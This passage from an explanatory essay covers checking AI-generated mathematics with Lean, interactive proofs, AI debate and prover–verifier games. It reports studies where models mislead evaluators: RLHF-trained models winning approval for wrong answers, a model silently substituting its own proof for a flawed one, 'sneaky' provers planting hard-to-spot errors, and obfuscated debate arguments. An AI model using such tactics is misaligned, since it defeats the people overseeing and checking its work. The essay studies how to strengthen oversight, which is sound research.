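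Reports also conflict on whether the results were officially endorsed. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes them as confirmed by an advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted. But according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group itself stressed that taking part did not amount to validating anything. The group's own statement should settle the question.

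Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the model's failures as well. The model tried about 4,000 problems, so the 372 families are a selection. This matters much less for a formalised result, because a valid certificate is just as good even if it was the only success in 4,000 attempts. But a reader of an unformalised proof needs a prior estimate of whether it is correct, and that depends on how often the model writes convincing proofs of false statements.

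Sutherland is also sceptical about how the model produced the results. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to Engadget, he told *Scientific American* that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. Lean can't verify these claims because it can confirm only a theorem, not how it was discovered.

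### The Navier–Stokes claim

OpenAI's most famous claim came a month earlier and concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official description lists four statements, A to D, and proving any one would settle the problem. In A and B, flows always stay smooth, while in C and D a flow can break down, either in unbounded space (C) or in a space that repeats like wallpaper (D).

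On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D. About 10,000 AI agents working together found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra, a different OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to formalise it in Lean. In the solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and sets off a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite.

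Mathematicians generally believe the result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) attributes their confidence to the Lean check. But they have learned little from the paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the 166-page manuscript "is not written for humans". He thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting.

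The Clay Institute is more cautious and calls the problem "apparently" solved, Mediafax reports. TVP World's *openai claims ai solved a millennium prize math problem* says the Institute will consider a prize only after a solution has appeared in an approved academic outlet, withstood at least two years of scrutiny and won broad acceptance. OpenAI does not intend to claim the money.

A complication appeared in October. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the Lean code with the written paper and found that the two don't match. They start with a simple case to show how this can happen. Let

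p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

and suppose someone wants to prove that p(x) is never negative when x ≥ −1. The statement is true, because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither factor is negative in that range. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead. At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a correct proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it.

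The model had quietly replaced the written argument, but anyone who looked only at the result would think that Lean had confirmed the original. The test was whether the Lean code proved the statement, so a model could pass by repairing a mistake or by finding a completely different proof. If the written proof is wrong, the model can pass only by departing from it.

The two mismatches they describe in the Navier–Stokes paper are more technical. In one lemma, the paper controls m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the Lean code needs m + 5. The functions are smooth, so they have derivatives of every order, and the extra one evidently did not invalidate the final theorem. But Lean has not confirmed the lemma as printed. The other mismatch concerns a pressure term, which the paper bounds using one measure of the fluid's speed. The Lean code proves a different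 bound by a different argument, and that bound also depends on how sharply the velocity varies from place to place.

The authors do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Hansen gave the same judgement in the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Because this acceptance comes from critics, it is good evidence that the theorem is true.

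How much the mismatch matters depends on what the reader wants. The Lean proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a flow can break down. A mathematician who wants to use the lemma in her own work can't rely on the Lean proof and has to check the printed one as she would any other.

Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that faithfully translating mathematical text is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including deciding whether programs halt. Their claim is about a procedure that would work on every text, so Christiano's reply to the halting example applies here too. A checker who can't tell whether a passage matches its formal version can send it back and ask for a clearer one. Software can also help with the comparison. When the authors showed GPT-6 Astra the two passages, it identified each mismatch in a little over three minutes, though they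 had told it what they suspected.

### What remains to be trusted

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* argues that because anyone can run the Lean check, nobody has to take OpenAI's word for the mathematics. This is nearly right, but anyone who runs the check still relies on the checking program and on somebody's reading of the formal statement.

Some proof assistants have had faults that led them to accept false statements. A small kernel makes such faults less likely, and running the proof through a second, independently written checker makes them less likely to go unnoticed. The trusted part can still be larger than it looks. The Flyspeck team proved one portion of the argument in another proof assistant, Isabelle, and brought the conclusion into HOL Light as an assumption, so a reader also has to trust that the conclusion means the same thing in both systems.

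The person running the check should also confirm that the proof is complete. Lean lets users write `sorry` in place of a proof they haven't written yet, and it lets them add axioms, which it accepts without proof. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements of the prize problems, therefore accepts a solution only if it contains no `sorry` and uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. A single command lists the axioms a proof depends on.

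Checking the formal statement takes more judgement. As Quanta Magazine notes, people still have to make sure that what Lean has proved is equivalent to what mathematicians set out to prove. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. An author who forgets this can write a formula that looks the same as the textbook's but means something else. A statement can also be true but worthless because nothing satisfies its conditions.

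I think misreading the statement is a greater risk for most users than a fault in the kernel. Thousands of people rely on the same kernel, so they have many chances to find a fault in it. A new statement may have only a handful of readers, and the machine that wrote the proof may also have written the statement.

Anyone can compare the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes problem with the official description, which Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote long before OpenAI's model existed. For the October manuscripts, there may be less to compare. According to Infobae, several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the mathematicians are right, some of these results have no earlier human statement to compare with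 the formal one.

Even a famous problem may have no usable formal statement. Another of the Millennium problems is to put Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, on a firm mathematical footing and prove that it has a property called a mass gap. Reservoir's collection marks its Lean version of this problem as incomplete and not a valid target, so a correct formal proof of that version would not solve the real problem.

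OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved the first part, that the theory exists. OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page proof. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. Until then, everyone else can judge the claim only by how much they trust OpenAI and the committee.

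## Checking by questioning the presenter or by hearing a rival

A checker given a certificate can only read it. A checker who can also ask the presenter questions, some of them chosen at random, can test claims that have no known short certificate.

Suppose a presenter claims that two networks of points and lines are different, and not one network drawn in two ways. If one is a ring of six points and the other is two separate rings of three, the difference is easy to see. But for two tangled networks of thirty points each, the claim means that none of the roughly 2.65 × 10^32 ways of matching their points makes the lines match too. A single matching that did would prove the networks are the same, but there is no known kind of short certificate that can prove the difference for every pair that differs.

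In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a game for checking a presenter's claim that two networks are different. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, redraws it with its points shuffled and unlabelled, and asks the presenter which one it was. If the networks differ, a presenter who can tell them apart always answers correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled drawing is equally likely to have come from either, so even a presenter with unlimited computing power can only guess. A presenter making a false claim therefore passes one round half the time, and ten rounds with probability 1/1,024.

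The coin toss has to stay secret, because a presenter who saw it could answer correctly every time. The checker ends up almost certain that the networks differ, but with no idea where.

### How far questions can reach

Computer scientists call this kind of game an interactive proof. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The result, IP = PSPACE, covers "no" answers as well as "yes" answers. A presenter could therefore convince a quick checker that no selection from a list of sixty numbers adds up to a given target, even if that fact has no short certificate.

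The main tool is a way to check an enormous sum without adding it up. A small case shows how it works. Let

f(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + y

and suppose the checker wants the sum of the four values that f takes when x and y are each 0 or 1. The values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the sum is 9. A bluffer says it is 11.

The checker asks the bluffer to add f(x, 0) and f(x, 1), leaving x open. The true answer is 7x + 1, which gives 1 at x = 0 and 8 at x = 1. These add up to 9, so the bluffer can't use it. He has to invent a formula whose two values add up to 11, such as 7x + 2. The checker then picks a random x from a range of a million numbers. If it is 5, the invented formula gives 37, but the true one gives 36. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the bluffer will almost certainly have to defend another false number.

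Now the presenter has to give a formula for f(5, y). The true formula is 16y + 10, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 36 and he needs 37, so he offers 17y + 10. The checker picks another random number, say y = 3, where the offered formula gives 61. He works out f(5, 3) himself and gets 58, so he knows the offered formula is false.

With two variables, this takes longer than adding up four numbers. With sixty variables, the sum would have 1.15 × 10^18 terms, but the checker would need only sixty rounds. If the formula contains no squares or higher powers, a bluffer would have at most a 60 in a million chance of escaping detection.

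Shamir's result is hard to use in practice because an honest presenter may need an impossible amount of computing power. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum addressed this in a 2008 paper on interactive proofs. In their method, the presenter does only a manageable amount of work beyond the computation itself, and the checker needs little more time than it takes to read the input. This would suit a customer who rents a powerful computer and doesn't trust its owner. The method works best for computations that many processors could share and finish in a few stages.

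Random checks can also save a checker from reading a whole proof. If one line in a thousand is false, a reader who looks at one random line finds it one time in a thousand. In 1992 computer scientists proved that a presenter can rewrite the evidence for any NP problem as a probabilistically checkable proof. A checker who reads a few bits of it, chosen at random, will catch a false claim at least half the time. After twenty repetitions, a false claim has about one chance in a million of escaping detection.

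The rewriting spreads every error across the text. One simple method replaces three bits with eight, one for each possible selection of the original bits, including the empty selection. Each new bit records whether its selection contains an odd number of 1s. The message 101 becomes 01011010, and 100 becomes 01001101. The originals differ in one place out of three, and the new versions differ in four out of eight. For longer messages, the share of places that differ is still exactly half, though practical methods use far more compact codes. The presenter must commit to the text before the checker decides where to look, and the checker must use some of those looks to test whether the text follows the code.

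These methods apply to claims that somebody can state as a formal computation, so a patient can't use them to check a diagnosis. A rival presenter can help with a wider range of claims, because the rival can lead the checker to the exact point in dispute and let the checker judge it.

### One number out of 1,024

Two accountants dispute the total of 1,024 numbers. A says it is 51,300 and B says it is 51,290. A judge who has no time to add them up asks each accountant to commit to a total for the first 512 numbers and a total for the rest. He checks that each accountant's subtotals add up to the total that accountant claimed. Since the accountants disagree about the whole, they must disagree about at least one half. The judge picks a disputed half and asks them to split it again.

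| Halvings | Numbers in dispute | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | 51,300 | 51,290 |
| 1 | 513 to 1,024 | 25,700 | 25,690 |
| 2 | 513 to 768 | 12,840 | 12,830 |
| 9 | 699 and 700 | 109 | 99 |
| 10 | 700 | 61 | 51 |

After ten halvings the accountants disagree about a single number, and the judge looks it up. He has done twenty additions instead of 1,023. If the number is 51, A was wrong. B's total may still be wrong too, because both accountants may have made the same mistake elsewhere. To accept it, the judge also needs to assume that one of them is honest and competent.

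Uriel Feige, Adi Shamir and Moshe Tennenholtz studied judges of this kind in *The Noisy Oracle Problem* in the late 1980s. They proved that a judge with little computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE with the help of several advisers, as long as at least one is honest (Reitwiessner, *From Smart Contracts to Courts with not so Smart Judges*, 2016). The judge doesn't need to know which one.

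Reitwiessner's example is a chess position in which one adviser says White can force a win and the other denies it. The judge makes them play it out, with the first adviser as White. The judge can then decide who was right knowing only which moves are legal, but the honest adviser has to play perfectly.

Reitwiessner wanted to use this on Ethereum, a shared computing network where every step costs money. Someone posts the result of a long calculation along with a deposit, and anyone who disagrees can put up a deposit and challenge it. The two sides then repeatedly halve the disputed part of the calculation until one step remains, and the network runs that step. The loser forfeits the deposit, so few people should try to cheat as long as someone honest is watching. He estimates that a dispute over twenty billion steps would take 55 rounds, but his own formula gives about 46. He seems to have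 swapped two digits, since twenty billion is about 2^34, not 2^43.

### Debate between AI systems

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using the same idea to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. In theory, if both sides argue perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE this way, compared with only those in NP by judging an answer directly.

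"AI safety via debate" tested debate on images of handwritten digits, with a simple program as the judge. The judge could see only a few pixels of each image, and the debaters competed to show it pixels that supported their answers. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about software might go. One system writes a large change to a program, and a rival claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step, and the rival disputes a step that relies on a library of standard code. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the rival answers that the company runs a different version. A person can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding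 the rest of the program.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The rival in that example knew where to look, and so did the honest accountant, who could work out every subtotal. A dishonest presenter can try to split an argument so that his opponent doesn't know where to look.

Suppose, for example, that before 1903 a dishonest debater claims that 2^67 − 1 is prime. His opponent trusts Lucas's calculation and knows that the claim is false. A composite number always has a prime factor no greater than its square root, which here is about 12.1 billion. So the dishonest debater splits his claim in two, saying that there is no prime factor below six billion and none between six billion and the square root. At least one of these statements must be false, but the opponent can't tell which without factoring the number, as Cole did, and if he challenges a true one, he loses.

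In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They give a similar example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, but they don't think it would cause trouble in practice. The honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors, so he should not have to name a factor.

Their experience with human debaters and judges worried them, because they found that they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. To build one, a debater chooses a plausible subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater then argues for the subclaim in the same way, and repeats. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or relying on a large number of false claims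 that the opponent has failed to refute.

The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones are often long too. In one of their honest examples, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which they think is probably unreasonable. Even that might not be enough. If an argument needs all 100 of its steps, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 37%.

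Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely on debate only if looking at random parts of the argument would probably reveal a flaw. This requires the argument to be short, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to solve this by no longer requiring the opponent to find the flaw. In their version, Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is too high or too low, and splits it further. She earns points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and more points if the error is larger. In most rounds, the test is whether Bob's new estimates agree with his previous ones. In the last round, a person judges one small claim.

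Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, nine true and one false, and neither she nor Bob knows which is false. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true, which fits his view that Alice's main claim is wrong. Whichever subclaim she picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same thing again, he is off by about one point in the next round. Her obfuscation gains her very little because she can't find the flaw either.

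Bob's strategy takes a limited amount of computation beyond Alice's own, but he must be able to consult her abilities, as he could if both were copies of the same system. The theorem doesn't cover a rival much weaker than the presenter. The amount of computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so each claim has to be split into only a few parts.

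An honest Alice needs two more assumptions to be sure of winning. She must be able to answer every subclaim that comes up, and her argument must be stable, so that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε

If two-thirds of the studies of a drug support its use, roughly a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most studies support it. In this case ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on 100 steps and fails when any one of them does, ρ is 100.

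If a correct argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it. The protocol then remains sound but loses completeness. This is the safer way to fail, but it can exclude much of what the presenter knows if she can't put it in stable form. The original definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem, which three of the authors later found and fixed.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim to pursue. If Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her but fewer than half do, she is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she cites. Bob therefore has at least a one in four chance of catching a false claim if he picks one of her cited papers at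 random.

If each paper's support rests on other papers in the same way, three levels deep, Bob reaches a false claim at the bottom at least one time in 64. Running the debate 300 times would catch Alice about 99% of the time, whereas checking everything, with 99 papers in each split, would mean judging 970,299 claims. But if Alice says that exactly 50 of 99 papers support her, a single false claim would change the result. Bob might then have to check all 50, and under the new rules Alice loses even if she is right.

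This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average over many questions as the earlier one did. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats the human judge as a black box that it can question but not analyse. So Barnes and Christiano's objection still applies to long chains of reasoning in which every step matters. For mathematical proofs of this kind, a proof assistant is better because it can check every step with little effort. Debate is more promising where a conclusion rests on many separate pieces of evidence.

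### Experiments with people and machines

Early experiments mostly used questions about short stories that the judges could not read in full. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve people's answers. Michael and colleagues (2023) had better results with longer debates between skilled people who could quote from the story. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% after hearing a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters and reported that accuracy rose from 60% without help to 88% for human judges, and from 48% to 76% for AI judges.

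These judges lacked information more than skill, and a debater could supply what they were missing by quoting the right passage. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, so they tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with nothing hidden from the judge. A stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. In a comparison condition, the judge heard only the proposer.

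Debate helped in three of the five pairings of models. In those three, it raised a score that weights right and wrong answers equally, with gains of 7 to 16 percentage points. The judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. The judges also did less checking once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. We can't tell from this experiment which problem matters more, because they occurred together and in only two pairings. But a critic can't help much if the judge treats the criticism as another opinion and doesn't test it.

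*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read either a single AI adviser's arguments or a debate between two AI systems, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a single adviser's arguments.

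This is weaker support for debate than it may seem. The percentages correspond to a rise from 38 to 53 people out of 92, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than chance. The debate group also started ten points lower than the other group, which left it more room to improve. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate's effect on AI judges depended on the model. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no instructions about what to believe beforehand, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges role-playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19 were more accurate after debates than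 human judges (78.5% versus 70.1%).

A debate can also reward good presentation over the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested 369 people on detective stories and found that a slanted presentation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side it favoured, whether or not that side was right.

Some researchers now use debate to train models as well as to judge their answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker model accepted its solutions. Adding a critic raised its best accuracy only from 72.6% to 74.7%, but the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The critic needed a strict word limit because, without one, it won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge mistook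 for quality.

Nearly all of these experiments measured whether the judge reached the right verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that researchers have paid far less attention to whether judges who reject a flawed solution have found the actual flaw. A judge who rejects a wrong proof by objecting to a sound step reaches the right verdict, but would also reject a correct proof that contained that step. To make it easier to test whether judges find the actual flaw, Recchia and colleagues published long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on where the errors are. They used these to test how well AI models criticise solutions, and left the test of debate judges to others.

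## Training a strong solver to write for a weak checker

A presenter can also learn to write so that a weaker checker can find any mistakes without a rival's help. Developers shape how AI models write largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to give answers like the ones a scoring rule rewards. For mathematics, the rule often rewards a correct final answer and ignores everything before it.

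Rewarding a solver only for correct answers can make its solutions harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family this way on school word problems. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it worked each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible even though the answers were still right. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging these solutions as they did with less heavily trained ones. The harm was worst on problems that the model often got wrong, where people most need to check.

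Legibility here means how well a given checker can tell right answers from wrong ones by reading what the presenter wrote. It differs from readability, because a smooth argument for a wrong answer can be very easy to read. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) also found that training only for correctness made reasoning harder to follow, but its score for how easy the reasoning is to read and understand fell by only 2.1 points, from about 93.

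### Rewarding approval

An obvious remedy is to reward solutions that people approve of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model trains to score well on those predictions. But the first model may also learn to win approval for wrong answers.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students who knew the programming language well had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers compared people's verdicts on 250 questions per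 task before and after the model's training.

For the stories, they tried two rewards, one from a model of people's judgements on the same kind of question and one from a model of chatbot users' general preferences. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This was a reasonable stand-in, since people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

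| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific ratings | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the trained models' answers, but the answers were hardly more likely to be right. The student programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain the extra approvals. But those programs were more tangled and had fewer separate functions, so the students relied on tests more than on reading. In one example, the trained model's wrong program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the full set, but was easier to catch because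 the faulty code was in a separate function.

Later work casts doubt on the story results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short during training that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered. The reward model received no story text. When they supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and prompted it to reason first, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They re-ran only one of the two story experiments and did not repeat the tests on people.

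*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argued that cutting long texts is common in practice, and that withholding the story imitates people who have no time to read it. Some checkers certainly lack the time. But when a presenter can't find the right answer and the judge can't recognise it, the presenter has little to gain except by persuasion. We can therefore learn little from the story experiments about what happens when both sides can see the evidence.

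The programming result holds up better. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. But only ten students took part, and the rise in their error rate barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Wen and colleagues also report that models rewarded for being correct misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the particular reward, and a better one might avoid it.

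### The prover–verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues wanted a reward for solutions that are both correct and easy to check. They adapted a game that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021, in which a strong model, the prover, writes solutions for a weak model, the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. The two models trained on separate halves of the problems, and each round went as follows:

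1. The verifier trains on right and wrong solutions to the same problems and learns to give the right ones higher scores.
2. The researchers freeze the verifier and train the prover against it. For each problem, an instruction puts the prover in either a helpful or a sneaky role. The helpful prover earns rewards for right solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and the sneaky prover for wrong ones.
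3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training material. Both models then return to their original state, and the next round begins.

An invented example shows how the rewards work. Suppose the prover writes four solutions to one problem, and the verifier's scores are measured from their average:

| Answer | Verifier's score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
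| Right | +4 | +4 | −4 |
| Wrong | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Right | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −5 | −1 | −1 |

In the third row, the helpful prover has the right answer but loses a point because its argument scored below average. A prover trained only for correctness would get full marks for the same solution.

The sneaky role gives the verifier mistakes that are increasingly hard to spot. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, a sneaky solution set the problem up correctly but calculated 5 × 9 as 36. By the third round, a sneaky solution calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, so a checker who looks only at the arithmetic will miss that Shawna should be three times Aliya's age, not five.

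The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness ahead of being convincing, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two roles developed different writing styles, so the verifier could tell which role had written a solution without checking the solution itself. With the reward in the table, the styles also differed at first, but by the last round a small program could hardly tell them apart.

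### Why the verifier commits first

Suppose the sneaky prover had to commit to its solutions first, and all of its mistakes were in addition. A verifier that checked only addition would judge every solution correctly, but it would accept any mistake in multiplication. If the verifier commits first, the sneaky prover can search for mistakes that the verifier misses, so the verifier is safe only if there are none.

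Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the game where the verifier moves first (a Stackelberg game), an outcome is stable if and only if it has both completeness and soundness. The proof assumes that the prover can produce any solution and that both players always find their best move. Real models can't do this, so the training only approximates the game. While the verifier is frozen, the prover can find its weaknesses, and the verifier can learn from them in the next round.

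The verifier became harder to fool. To test this, the researchers trained new sneaky provers in three ways. Against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, none of these attacks succeeded after the first round of training. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fifth round. The researchers acknowledge that these tests are far from complete. The results support soundness only against the attackers they tried, and one with more time or a different method might still succeed.

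The gap in size between the two models also mattered. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power was apparently too weak to judge the solutions, and training became unstable and produced gibberish. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. One possible reason is that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

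### What people could check

The training used no human opinions about legibility, so solutions written for a small model would not necessarily be easier for people to check. To test this, Kirchner and colleagues had 75 contractors judge solutions from different stages of training, with at most 45 seconds for each. The contractors couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper, and nobody told them whether their verdicts were right. Half of the solutions they saw from each stage were wrong. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

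People's accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose over the rounds, and they reached correct verdicts faster. The paper charts both results but doesn't give the percentages. By the end, people judged the solutions about as accurately as they had judged the model's solutions before training. The game had therefore preserved legibility without improving it, while the model learned to solve many more problems.

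The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. People became worse at judging them over the rounds, which suggests that mistakes that fool a small model also tend to fool people. But this result comes from an earlier pilot study with ten contractors, who had a minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their accuracy. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed.

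In the same pilot, the researchers tested a version of the game that rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct. The verifiers became somewhat more robust, but people's accuracy did not change significantly. Given the pilot's flaws, this is only weak evidence that the reward for correctness is what helps people.

This method needs a correct answer for every training problem, because without one nobody could tell which solutions to reward in either role. The developers must train on problems they can already mark and hope that the prover keeps writing legibly on problems they can't. Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether it does, because they used only one kind of problem. They also note that some knowledge is hard to put into words. People easily recognise a face, for example, but struggle to explain how.

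### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, at about 60% versus 80% according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax. According to OpenAI's summary, the game achieved half the improvement of training for correctness alone.

Whether legibility is worth the lost accuracy depends on how the answers will be used. If nobody will check them, the model that is right 80% of the time is better than the one that is right 60% of the time. But as an invented example, suppose a checker accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones when the solutions are hard to follow, and 90% and 10% when they are legible. Out of 100 answers from the more accurate model, the checker would accept 56 right ones and 8 wrong ones. Out of 100 from the legible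 model, the checker would accept 54 right ones and 4 wrong ones. Losing two right answers to avoid four wrong ones is a good trade if acting on a wrong answer is harmful.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by splitting the work between two models. One would find the answer by any method, and the other would turn the result into something a person can check. Kim and Lee built a system of this kind. They first trained a solver only for correctness and froze it. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work for a small verifier while keeping the same final answer. A sneaky version of the translator argued for wrong answers. The researchers gave it the right answer in advance so that it could avoid it.

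| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained with the older game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. Kim and Lee compared it with their own version of the older game. They say that the prover in that game may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof, so the 34.6-point gap probably overstates how much the translator helps.

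The more serious limitation is that they did not test the solutions on people. They observed that the translator's solutions generally became shorter and better organised, but that doesn't show that people can catch more mistakes in them. Their models were also small. The verifier had about a fifth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the solver, and a preliminary run with a smaller verifier produced little visible improvement in legibility.

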